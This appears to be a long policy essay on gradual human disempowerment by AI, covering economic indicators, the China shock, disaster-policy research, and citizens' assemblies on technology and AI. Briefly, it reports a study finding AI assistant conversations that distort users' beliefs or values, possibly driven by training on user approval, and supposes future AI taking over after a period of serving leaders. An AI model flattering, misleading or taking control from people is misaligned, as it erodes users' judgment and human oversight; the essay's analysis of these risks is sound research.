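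In a more serious reply, Duvenaud expects that every party will promise to protect jobs and human oversight, but that competition with other countries will stop them all from delivering. He also thinks that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict protest to avoid collapse. Today's governments have to let people move around freely because they need them to go to work.

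The strength of this competition would depend on how much it costs to support people. Suppose that support takes 20% of a country's output. If output grows tenfold and the support stays the same in real terms, it takes 2%, and a rival that abandoned its citizens would gain very little. Duvenaud accepts that a long, comfortable period like this could happen. He is more worried about what comes afterwards, when people have to compete with AI for land and energy. So his argument is much stronger for the distant future than for the next decade or two, unless governments are already in an arms race that takes everything they can spare.

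### Would AI warn people?

AI systems that serve their users faithfully could warn them that they are losing power. Davidson thinks this would be enough for the heads of the leading states and AI companies, who are few enough to reach an agreement. One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Another thinks that some leaders would knowingly accept a bargain that gave them a century of wealth and power before their AI took over. Their rivals might have to accept similar bargains to keep up.

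It also matters whom a government's AI serves. Kulveit argues that if it serves the institution, elected leaders could end up approving whatever the AI recommends, and that if it serves the president personally, the country starts to become a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders would not notice they were losing control and change the AI's goals.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could give people false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or get them to act against their values. For example, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to write her letter to the council, then send it even though it does not reflect her view.

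Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some cases people sent messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up from users more often than usual. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training AI on users' immediate approval may be part of the cause, or that people may like to defer. An AI company that wants its assistant to give unwelcome warnings may therefore have to accept lower ratings.

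### Would visible harm bring correction?

Davidson also argues that a slow danger gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help, so much of the work can wait. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that almost everyone has an interest in preventing it, including most powerful people, who could lose out to their rivals. Jedlička expects people to react even earlier, in a "social singularity", a sudden social change that people bring about before advanced AI arrives because they expect it.

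The main reply is that people may have less power to respond by the time the harm is obvious. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), deeper automation concentrates wealth further and faster, so governments have less time to intervene cheaply.

The two sides make different assumptions about ownership, speed and competition.

| | If ordinary people keep their influence | If they lose it |
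|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Most people own enough capital to live on, or control a state that taxes it for them | A few people own most AI, and everyone else lives on payments they cannot protect |
| Speed | People notice the harm while they can still strike, vote and tax | Society cannot easily do without AI by the time the harm is clear |
| Competition between states | Governments agree on limits, or can afford to support people without falling behind | Governments that spend on people lose to governments that spend on machines |

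Present conditions support the pessimists' view of ownership, at least in the United States. There is little evidence about speed, so early measurement is valuable to both sides.

### What to measure

Unemployment is a lagging indicator because firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. People lose legal rights even later. International IDEA's *GSoD Indices Codebook v10* (2026) describes one of the most detailed democracy datasets, which covers 174 countries and draws on 155 indicators. The data published in June 2026 end in 2025, so they could not show a right that a country lost in January 2026.

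Hiring of young workers should change early, since a firm can leave a junior post empty without announcing it. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, using American payroll records, that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to employment in less exposed jobs. That figure is over a year old, and AI has improved greatly since. The sources of government revenue and the decisions that officials hand over to AI could also change well before anyone loses a right.

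| Channel | Indicator | Latest value | Delay | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI, relative to other jobs | Down 13% from late 2022 to mid-2025 | Months | Higher interest rates also reduced hiring in software |
| Spending | Share of US consumer spending by people outside the top tenth of earners | About half | Up to a year | A stock market boom lowers it even if nobody loses a job |
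| Taxes | Share of US federal revenue that employers withhold from pay | 67% in fiscal 2025 | Weeks | A tax cut for companies raises it |
| Withholding cooperation | Smallest number of workers who could stop an essential service | No published figure | Short, if operators have to report it | Staff may be unable to switch the machines off |
| Votes | Share of deliberate errors that officials catch in AI recommendations | No published figure | Months | Officials may notice an error and say nothing |

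A change in one of these figures could easily have another cause. It would be more worrying if young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI fell for several years while taxes on wages made up less of the government's revenue and officials caught fewer errors.

Delegated decisions are the hardest to measure. *I started with a workplace question* calls for indicators of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people keep. Counting how many officials use AI would not help, because, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, many figures on AI adoption cannot distinguish uses that give people more control from uses that give them less. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may still be building exactly what they want.

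Approval rates also don't show how carefully officials check an AI's recommendations. An official who accepts 99% of them may be careless, or may be carefully checking a system that is right 99% of the time. The post suggests sending overseers examples they should reject and seeing whether they do. If a welfare office's staff caught 90 of 100 planted errors one year and 40 two years later, their oversight would have weakened even if the AI had become more accurate. A commenter adds that the test would miss some failures, such as when officials spot an error but fear legal liability if they admit it, or when the office takes months to act.

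### Indices proposed since 2025

Several researchers have tried to measure human influence as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, where AI systems also count as earning income for their work:

human economic power = human wages / (human wages + AI wages)

If people earn $9 trillion and AI systems earn $1 trillion, people's share of the total is 0.9. This measure is easy to understand, but somebody has to estimate what AI systems' work is worth because they do not receive wages. It also leaves out income from property, so a billionaire who lives on dividends is not counted.

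*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a broader scale, from 0 for no meaningful human influence to 1 for strong influence. The scale is conceptual, without measurements, and does not specify how influence is divided among people. A country run by a thousand shareholders could therefore get a high score. Any index meant to protect ordinary people would need a separate figure for people with little property.

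*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture with four parts: who produces culture, who selects what people see, how much of their social time people spend with other people, and how diverse AI-generated culture is. The index counts human selection as meaningful only if somebody can override the algorithm and does so often enough. That rule could reward pointless overrides when the algorithm is working well. Planting errors and checking whether people override them would avoid this problem.

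*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a way to measure how much power different groups have to shape AI, and notes that no combined index tracks such shifts. *Tracking AI Influence* is a small public website set up to collect figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and the state. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding* suggests that economic trouble, poor public information and divided elites make a state more vulnerable to such backsliding.

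Sharma and colleagues have gone furthest in collecting data. In conversations on which users had sent feedback, they found that moderate or severe risks to users' judgment seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study measures influence over a person's own choices, but someone could make excellent personal decisions with AI while losing all influence over the government.

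Some losses become visible only when people try to use their influence. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential* compares the process to a bank failure, slow at first and then sudden, and argues that nobody can tell whether an organisation can do something until it tries. Governments could therefore hold drills. A health ministry might switch off its AI for a week each year to see whether its staff could still manage hospital waiting lists. The drill would delay some patients' treatment, but a ministry that failed it would still have time to hire and train people.

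## Why societies tend to act only after a shock

Early indicators are useful only if somebody acts on them. Governments often wait until a harm is obvious, sometimes for good reasons.

David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can still change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

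In the 1900s a British royal commission on motor cars worried about the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. Hardly anyone foresaw smog, or suburbs where people have to drive to buy milk. A government that wanted far fewer cars today would have to rebuild whole towns and overcome opposition from carmakers, their workers and most drivers. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this kind of opposition, which comes from people who have gained an interest in a technology's survival. With AI, the opponents could include anyone whose pension fund owns shares in AI companies, and any hospital that no longer employs people who can do the work without AI.

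Collingridge still thought some control was possible. He advised societies to prefer technologies that are easy to correct, keep several options open, and avoid depending on a few very large installations. He also thought people could avoid big mistakes by learning from similar past decisions, even when they know little about a new technology.

### How a problem gets attention

Politicians can work on only a few problems at a time. Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem tends to go through a cycle. Experts know about the problem for years while the public ignores it. Then a dramatic event alarms people and makes them confident that somebody can fix it. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They get bored or discouraged, and their attention moves to another problem. Downs thought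 this cycle was most likely when a problem hurts only a minority.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why some alarms produce laws and others do not. A policy window opens when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal already exists, and the political mood favours action. The window may close within months, which is too soon to design a policy from scratch. Successful advocates have often had their proposal ready for years.

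Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the events that open many of these windows. It defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and harmful, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time. For example, in March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been arguing about oil spill laws since the 1970s, and in August 1990 it passed one that required companies to phase in tankers with double hulls.

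Gradual disempowerment is unlikely to produce a single shocking event like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. If the labour share of income falls by a third of a percentage point a year, no day is noticeably worse than the one before. AI could still cause other focusing events, such as a famous company dismissing half its staff in a week. The government would then probably turn to whatever proposals were ready. If those covered only redundancy pay and retraining, it might help the dismissed workers without changing who owns AI or how the state raises money.

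### Voters reward relief more than prevention

Elected politicians have another reason to wait. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters reward presidents for disaster spending, using results from more than 3,000 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up federal spending in the three years before each election, with separate totals for relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They then compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national vote swings and disaster damage.

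Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004, while disasters caused $16.5 billion a year in damage.

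Yet preparedness seems to have saved far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on it over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of preparedness saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences also keep working in later cycles. They value each cycle's savings at about a third less than the previous cycle's, because defences wear out and the money could have earned interest elsewhere. Each dollar spent then saves about $5.00 in the first cycle, $3.40 in the second, $2.30 in the third, and so on, for a total of about $15.

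The $15 figure is very uncertain, since the margin of error on the 0.105% implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average for projects the government chose to fund. If officials had already picked the most urgent ones, the next dollar would save less. And the government did not allocate the money at random, so places that received more preparedness money may have differed from others in ways the study could not measure.

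The study also does not prove that voters dislike prevention. They rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so voters may have overlooked it because a levee is less noticeable than a cheque. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and residents in planning for disasters. The Democratic vote held up about two points better there than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, but it fits the idea that voters can reward prevention when they see it.

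Even a catastrophe may not hold the public's attention for long. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government planned to finish better flood defences by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of the city's residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, so the true drop was probably smaller, but it looks a lot like Downs's cycle of rising and fading public attention.

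People can learn from a disaster that happens somewhere else, as Californians did from Hurricane Katrina. In January 2005, before the hurricane, experts had called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb." In 2006, with Katrina in mind, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, including many who lived far from the valley.

### The China shock

The closest economic precedent for AI displacing workers may be the "China shock", the loss of American jobs as imports from China surged in the 1990s and 2000s. Economists expected some workers to lose their jobs, but most thought these workers would soon find new ones, so the harm would be spread thinly across the country.

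David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured the effect of China's exports by comparing American areas that made the kinds of goods China began to export, such as furniture, with areas that did not. Americans might have been buying more furniture for other reasons, so the economists used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the change that came from China. *The China Shock* (2016), their review of this research, reports several estimates for 1999 to 2011, when American manufacturing lost 5.8 million jobs.

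| What the estimate includes | Jobs lost to Chinese imports |
|---|---|
| Factories competing directly with the imports | 560,000 |
| Those factories and their suppliers in manufacturing | 985,000 |
| Suppliers outside manufacturing as well | 2.0 million |
| Local effects, such as laid-off workers spending less | 2.4 million |

Even the highest figure is less than 2% of American jobs, but the losses were concentrated in a few places. The areas around Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, faced some of the strongest Chinese competition in the country. In 2000, 43% of working-age people around Hickory had a manufacturing job, and only 16% had a degree. Around Raleigh, 17% worked in manufacturing and 34% had a degree. Places like Raleigh coped much better with the competition.

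Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, followed the exposed areas until 2019. China's share of the market had levelled off around 2010, yet employment in these areas had not recovered nine years later. About 86% of the loss in manufacturing jobs was reflected in a fall in the proportion of people with any job. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults under 40. The employment rate did eventually recover in areas with many graduates, largely because some people left.

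Government aid replaced little of the lost income. *The China Shock* compares areas whose exposure to Chinese imports differed by $1,000 per worker. Over a decade, annual wage income fell by $549 more per adult in the more exposed areas, while government payments rose by only $58 more per person. Most of the extra payments came from Social Security and Medicare, which people received after retiring or qualifying as disabled.

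The United States had a programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, that dated from 1962 and paid for retraining and income support for workers who could show that trade had cost them their jobs. Autor and colleagues call it "far too small" to have reached most of them. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021) describes its effect on average income in the exposed areas as "vanishingly small". Help also came late by design, because workers could apply only once their jobs were gone or under threat. Autor and colleagues published their first major study of the China shock in 2013, after the surge in imports was over. Congress let the programme lapse for newly displaced workers in 2022.

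When a strong political response came, it did little to help the people who had lost their jobs. Nationalist politicians gained most in the areas that trade had hit hardest. The Trump administration cited the China shock to justify tariffs, but Autor and colleagues report that these raised prices without increasing employment in the protected industries. Waiting for a shock can therefore make policy worse as well as later.

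These findings compare areas, so they show how much worse the ones exposed to Chinese competition did, but they can't by themselves show how the whole country fared. Some factories would have closed even without that competition, because of automation or imports from other countries.

### Is AI an easier or a harder case?

In some ways AI is a harder case. When a furniture factory closed in North Carolina, everyone in town knew. If a firm uses AI instead of hiring ten graduates, those graduates may never learn that the jobs would have existed.

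Growth can also hide the harm. The average American gained about 0.2% of income from the China shock, according to estimates from economic models. Autor and colleagues calculate that with a gain of this size, areas containing 33% of the population were worse off overall. Even if they assume a much larger benefit from cheaper goods, areas with 6% of the population still lost. The national average showed a small gain in both cases. AI could raise average income by far more than trade with China did, which would make the people who lose from it even harder to see in the averages.

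The China shock also left most Americans with their economic leverage, because the country still needed nurses, drivers and office workers. People in Hickory could vote alongside them. If AI replaced most workers, people would have little economic leverage left by the time they were sure they needed help.

In other ways, it might be easier to act on AI. Office workers live in every constituency, and many are educated, well connected and used to dealing with officials. Politicians might have ignored furniture workers for ten years, but they would find it harder to ignore accountants. Downs's cycle also depends on most people escaping the harm, so public interest may not fade if the harm reaches the majority. But if AI displaces one occupation at a time, each group of workers may be too small to get much help, and people in other occupations may be glad of cheaper services.

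Educated places may not recover from AI as they did from the China shock. Their employment rates recovered then mainly because people moved away, and less because employers added jobs. Moving away would help much less if AI were reducing office jobs everywhere at once.

### The case for waiting

People have often wrongly predicted that machines would cause mass unemployment. In 1964 a group of prominent Americans warned President Johnson that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. By 1969, unemployment had fallen from about 5% to 3.5%. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025, and patients would have waited longer for their scans if medical schools had taken his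 advice.

Early rules can also be wrong. A British law of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour, or 2 in towns, and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines. Parts of it still applied to the first petrol cars thirty years later, and it did nothing to prevent the problems cars eventually caused.

These failures are a good reason to distrust precise dates. They are weaker evidence that AI will never replace most workers, because earlier machines left plenty of tasks that only people could do. But the 1964 warning also described the machines of its time as different from all earlier ones, so anyone who says the same of AI today should explain what would prove them wrong.

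Whether to wait depends partly on whether people will still be able to correct a mistake later. Suppose an early rule costs 10 and would prevent the harm. If nobody acts early and the harm arrives, people can repair it for 30, as long as they still have enough influence to get the repair made. Otherwise they suffer a permanent loss of 200. (The numbers are invented.)

| Chance that people can still get the repair made | Average cost if the harm arrives | Acting early is cheaper if the chance of harm is above |
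|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 33% |
| 90% | 47 | 21% |
| 50% | 115 | 9% |

If the early rule has only a 50% chance of working, the figures in the last column double. Someone who thinks AI will probably not cause mass job loss could still want to act early if they doubt that people without jobs could win help afterwards. It could be reasonable to wait for better evidence if one is confident that voters will keep their influence.

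Governments usually have options between doing everything now and doing nothing. They can collect data, keep enough trained staff to run essential services, and write rules that expire unless legislators renew them. These measures follow Collingridge's advice because they cost little and are easy to reverse. Expensive or rigid measures, such as a heavy tax on all automation, need stronger evidence.

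### What Americans worry about now

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. In a poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64% said so, while 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Earlier in the year, the figure was 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and 71% in a May survey by YouGov (2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently, so these numbers do not show a trend. In the YouGov survey, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

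In the October poll, published in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Only about half considered it highly important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. The public therefore seems to want action before a disaster happens.

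But people can call any number of things important in a poll without choosing between them. Tokenfeed, a news digest, reported before the November midterm elections that AI and data centres were not near the top when people were simply asked what was on their minds. This is thin evidence, but it would help explain why politicians have promised so little in response to so much concern. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, which leaves an opening for a party that offers a convincing plan. Any such party would have to overcome distrust. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans in Pew's research had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI.

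When people name a specific worry, it is usually about jobs or bills. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota who imagines driverless trucks running on his motorway day and night. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% said their biggest concern about AI was higher electricity costs, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses.

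It is harder to tell whether people fear losing influence. Someone who wants AI to stay "under human control" may fear a system that escapes its makers, and might be content for a few executives to control it. Pew Research Center (2025) came closer when it found that a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, but a person could have that control and still have no influence over her government. Pollsters could ask directly whether people expect employers and politicians to need them less in ten years, and whether that would worry them even if their income were safe.

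### Local votes on data centres

Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres were a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. Some communities also voted directly on local data centre measures.

Residents who vote to block a data centre before it is built show a kind of foresight, because they act before their own bills rise or their own wells run low. But the usual objections to data centres, such as higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, are about harms that people elsewhere can already feel. In this respect the vote resembles California's decision to pay for levees after Katrina, when people saw what had happened to others and acted before it happened to them.

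Kingdon's theory helps explain why voters could act on data centres but not on the labour share. The data centres were a problem with a specific location, local planning rules offered a familiar remedy, and an election was already scheduled. No town can hold a vote on whether workers should receive a larger share of national income. The ballots also let people use their formal power directly on a question that matters to some of the world's richest companies.

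A vote that blocks a data centre may do little about gradual disempowerment, since a local bank can still replace its clerks with AI that runs in another state. A town could also drop its objections in return for cheaper electricity from the developer, which would not change who owns AI or whom it replaces. Officials could ask opponents whether they would accept a data centre that supplied its own power and water, and do so before a company applies to build, while the answer could still change the plan. If most said yes, their main concern would be the effect on local supplies and prices.

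## Consulting the public before harm is felt

Residents who vote against a data centre are usually responding to a plan that a company has already drawn up. Early public engagement involves people before products, investments or party positions make it hard to change course. It can establish what people would want if a technology did certain things, while they still have the influence to insist on it. It does not remove Collingridge's dilemma, because it cannot show what the technology will actually do.

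Organisers consult the public for four purposes. A city thinking of buying driverless buses might want to inform residents about them, or to learn residents' values, such as how they weigh cheaper fares against drivers' jobs. It might want to let residents decide, through a binding vote on the purchase. Or it might want to build a constituency, a group of people who will defend the result. Passengers and mechanics who helped write a safety rule are more likely to turn up to defend it if a later council tries to scrap it. People get angry when they think they have come for one purpose and the organisers have another, for example when they give up four Saturdays to decide something and then learn that the organisers only meant to inform them.

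### From the lottery to the report

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lottery who study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that a Swiss technical university held in November 2025.

The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses in the country's French-speaking areas. From these, 734 people filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers chose 40 by a lottery weighted to make the group resemble the region in age, sex, education and politics. This corrected some of the bias among volunteers. Graduates made up 44% of respondents and 49% of volunteers, but 38% of the final group. The organisers could still choose only from volunteers, and 39 in every 40 addresses produced none.

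On the first day the members heard a lecture on how AI works and talked to two members of parliament. On the second they questioned experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the third they reduced these to five issues and agreed on objectives for each. On the last day they wrote proposals, voted where they disagreed, and watched an editor correct the final wording on a large screen. They used no AI at any stage.

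A deliberative poll resembles an opinion survey. James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the steps. Organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced reading material, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they repeat the survey. Average opinions often change substantially, participants learn about the subject, and supporters of different parties can move closer together on complicated policies. Good polls also include a control group that does not deliberate, to help show whether opinions changed because of the news instead.

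South Korea's government used this method in 2017 to decide whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to cancel them but promised to respect the result. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that, among the 471 participants who took a side, 57.0% favoured building at the start, 59.3% after studying the materials and 59.2% after three days together. Deliberation hardly changed the balance. Its main effect was to reduce the share of the panel with no opinion from over a third to about 3%. Moon accepted the result, and work on the reactors resumed.

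The same paper reports an attempt to reproduce the poll with AI agents built from real respondents' survey records. The agents did not match the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed. So for now a government can't save money by consulting simulated citizens instead of real ones. Simulated citizens also couldn't defend the result afterward, as real participants could.

### Britain's debate about genetically modified crops

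By the time the British government asked the public about genetically modified (GM) crops, most of the interested parties had made up their minds. The European Union had licensed three types of GM maize in 1997–98, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. Shops had sold a GM tomato paste and then withdrawn it, and campaigners had attacked the government's GM test fields. The "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s had also made many people distrust officials about food.

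The debate, called GM Nation?, ran for six weeks from 3 June 2003. Its official evaluators, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, describe it in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005). Nine workshops had met the previous November so that participants, mostly ordinary people, could help set the questions. About 20,000 people then came to open meetings, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. Separately, 77 people recruited as a cross-section of the public met in ten closed groups, spent two weeks reading about GM crops, and met again.

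Just over half of the people in the open debate wanted no GM crops under any circumstances, whereas the closed groups preferred to delay them, according to The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*. Over two weeks of reading, the closed groups became more convinced of the medical benefits of genetic modification but also more worried about its risks. The biotechnology industry complained that campaigners had organised most of the questionnaires. People who took part in the open debate were indeed more opposed than the wider public. A survey for the evaluators found 36% of the public opposed, 13% in favour and 39% undecided, as GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports. Even so, 85% of the 1,363 people surveyed thought too little was known about the long-term effects on health, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*.

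In March 2004 the government approved one kind of GM maize in principle and opposed GM beet and oilseed rape (The Independent, *Beckett confirms go-ahead for GM maize*). This matched the results of the field tests, in which the beet and rape had been worse for farmland wildlife than ordinary crops and the maize had not. Within weeks Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up on it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The people at the open meetings got much of what they wanted, but probably not because of the debate. Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign that it had affected the government's decision.

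### Embryo research and mitochondrial donation

Britain began consulting the public earlier on embryo research. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in July 1978, and four years later the government appointed a 16-member inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Hundreds of organisations and individuals sent it evidence. In 1984 it recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, with a licence from a new public authority. At about that age the first trace of the body's main axis appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to enforce, such as a fixed number of days. Three members of the inquiry opposed all research on embryos.

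Even after the inquiry, MPs voted by 238 to 66 in February 1985 for a bill that would have banned the research. The bill failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. Scientists, doctors and families with inherited diseases then founded a campaign group, Progress, and spent five years lobbying MPs. The government consulted again in 1986. In April 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research, and the new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, opened the following year.

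Mitochondrial donation followed a similar route. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Doctors can help a woman whose mitochondria carry a serious disease to have a healthy child by combining the main genetic material from her egg with a donor's mitochondria. A 2008 law let ministers permit this later, with Parliament's approval. In 2012, before any British clinic could offer the treatment, the regulator held workshops and open meetings, surveyed almost 1,000 people and received over 1,800 questionnaires. It advised ministers that the public broadly supported the treatment with strict safeguards. Parliament approved it in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after the treatment.

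| | GM crops | Embryo research | Mitochondrial donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use when the consultation began | GM foods and crop trials | IVF | No treatment in Britain |
| Main consultation | Six weeks in 2003 | 1982–84 and 1986–87 | 2012 and 2014 |
| Decision | Approval in principle of one crop, which its owner dropped | Research up to 14 days, with a licence | Treatment, with a licence |

These cases differ in more than the timing of consultation, so they don't prove that early consultation works and late consultation doesn't. Embryo research offered help to identifiable families, while the first GM foods offered shoppers very little. The supporters of embryo research were mostly British doctors and universities, and the best-known GM company was the American firm Monsanto. Parliament could decide about embryos by itself, whereas the EU shared the decision on crops. The 1990 vote also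 came days after doctors announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease. Michael Mulkay, a sociologist who wrote a history of the embryo debate, stresses how well the research lobby organised.

Early consultation did not give opponents more power either. Most people who chose to answer the 2012 and 2014 questionnaires about mitochondrial donation opposed it, and the government went ahead. Critics could fairly say that the process made it easier for ministers to do what they already wanted. But Warnock's inquiry clearly did contribute a specific rule, six years before the decisive vote, which campaigners could defend and worried MPs could support.

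### Consultations that changed policy

Public consultation has had clearer influence elsewhere. In 1987 the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, began holding consensus conferences, in which about 15 ordinary people question experts for several days and write a report. Soon after the first one, on gene technology in industry and farming, parliament excluded projects on genetically modified animals from a national research programme, as the panel had asked.

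In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 Irish citizens considered the country's near-total ban on abortion. Almost two-thirds voted to recommend that abortion be available without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee took up their report, and in May 2018 voters repealed the ban by 66% to 34%. The assembly probably made it easier for nervous politicians to support the change, though public opinion had been moving that way for years. An assembly does not guarantee that the public will agree. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes that had started with a later assembly and that the government had reworded.

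Someone with the power to act was waiting for the results of the consultations in Denmark, Ireland and South Korea, but this has been true of few consultations on AI.

### What people have been asked about AI

AI companies ran some of the first large public consultations on AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans draft principles for AI. Anthropic trained an experimental model on these principles, and in 2024 it also used one of them, on respect for disabled people's rights, in training its Claude 3 models. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes this exercise and later forums. Meta's forum on chatbots, also in 2023, had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that the views of participants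 who used chatbots and those who did not moved closer together during the forum.

Since then governments and universities have joined in.

| Exercise | Sponsor | Subject | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish citizens' jury, late 2024 | A patients' and research organisation | AI in health care | 24 |
| US deliberative poll, October 2025 | Stanford University | Rules for AI that makes decisions about people | 254, with 340 in control groups |
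| Forum in the US and India, November 2025 | Six companies, with Stanford | How AI agents should behave | 503 |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | EPFL | AI in general | 40 |
| Edinburgh assembly, spring 2026 | University of Edinburgh | Skills, infrastructure, health data and oversight | 99, for one day |
| Engaged California, 2026 | State government | AI's effect on jobs and the economy | Over 2,700 |

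Participants in the company forum were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial tasks, but Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they became more open to it if the user had to approve the final step. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms rather than guess them. The sponsors, which included Microsoft, PayPal and Meta, praised the exercise. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists these findings but names no product or policy that Meta changed because of them.

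In Switzerland, assembly members came to view AI more favourably, but they did not become less demanding. In a questionnaire before the assembly, people could choose up to two priorities for AI policy, and only 9% of the choices went to preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly made work one of its five issues and asked for a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, as well as changes to unemployment insurance. The comparison is rough, since five issues leave more room for jobs than two priorities do, but it suggests that people may take AI's effect on incomes more seriously once they have time to think about it.

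California invited all residents to give their views on AI and work between 7 May and 2 July 2026, then held small-group discussions. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the ideas with the strongest support were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Governor Gavin Newsom's office says the recommendations will help guide policy. Anybody could answer the questionnaire, and about one Californian in 14,000 took part, so the results may not represent the state.

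Newsom had already acted on jobs. Miami Herald's *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers* (2026) describes his May order for a public dashboard of AI-related layoffs, a search for good retraining programmes, and work with unions on how collective bargaining could deal with AI. The questionnaire had been open for only two weeks, so its results cannot have prompted the order.

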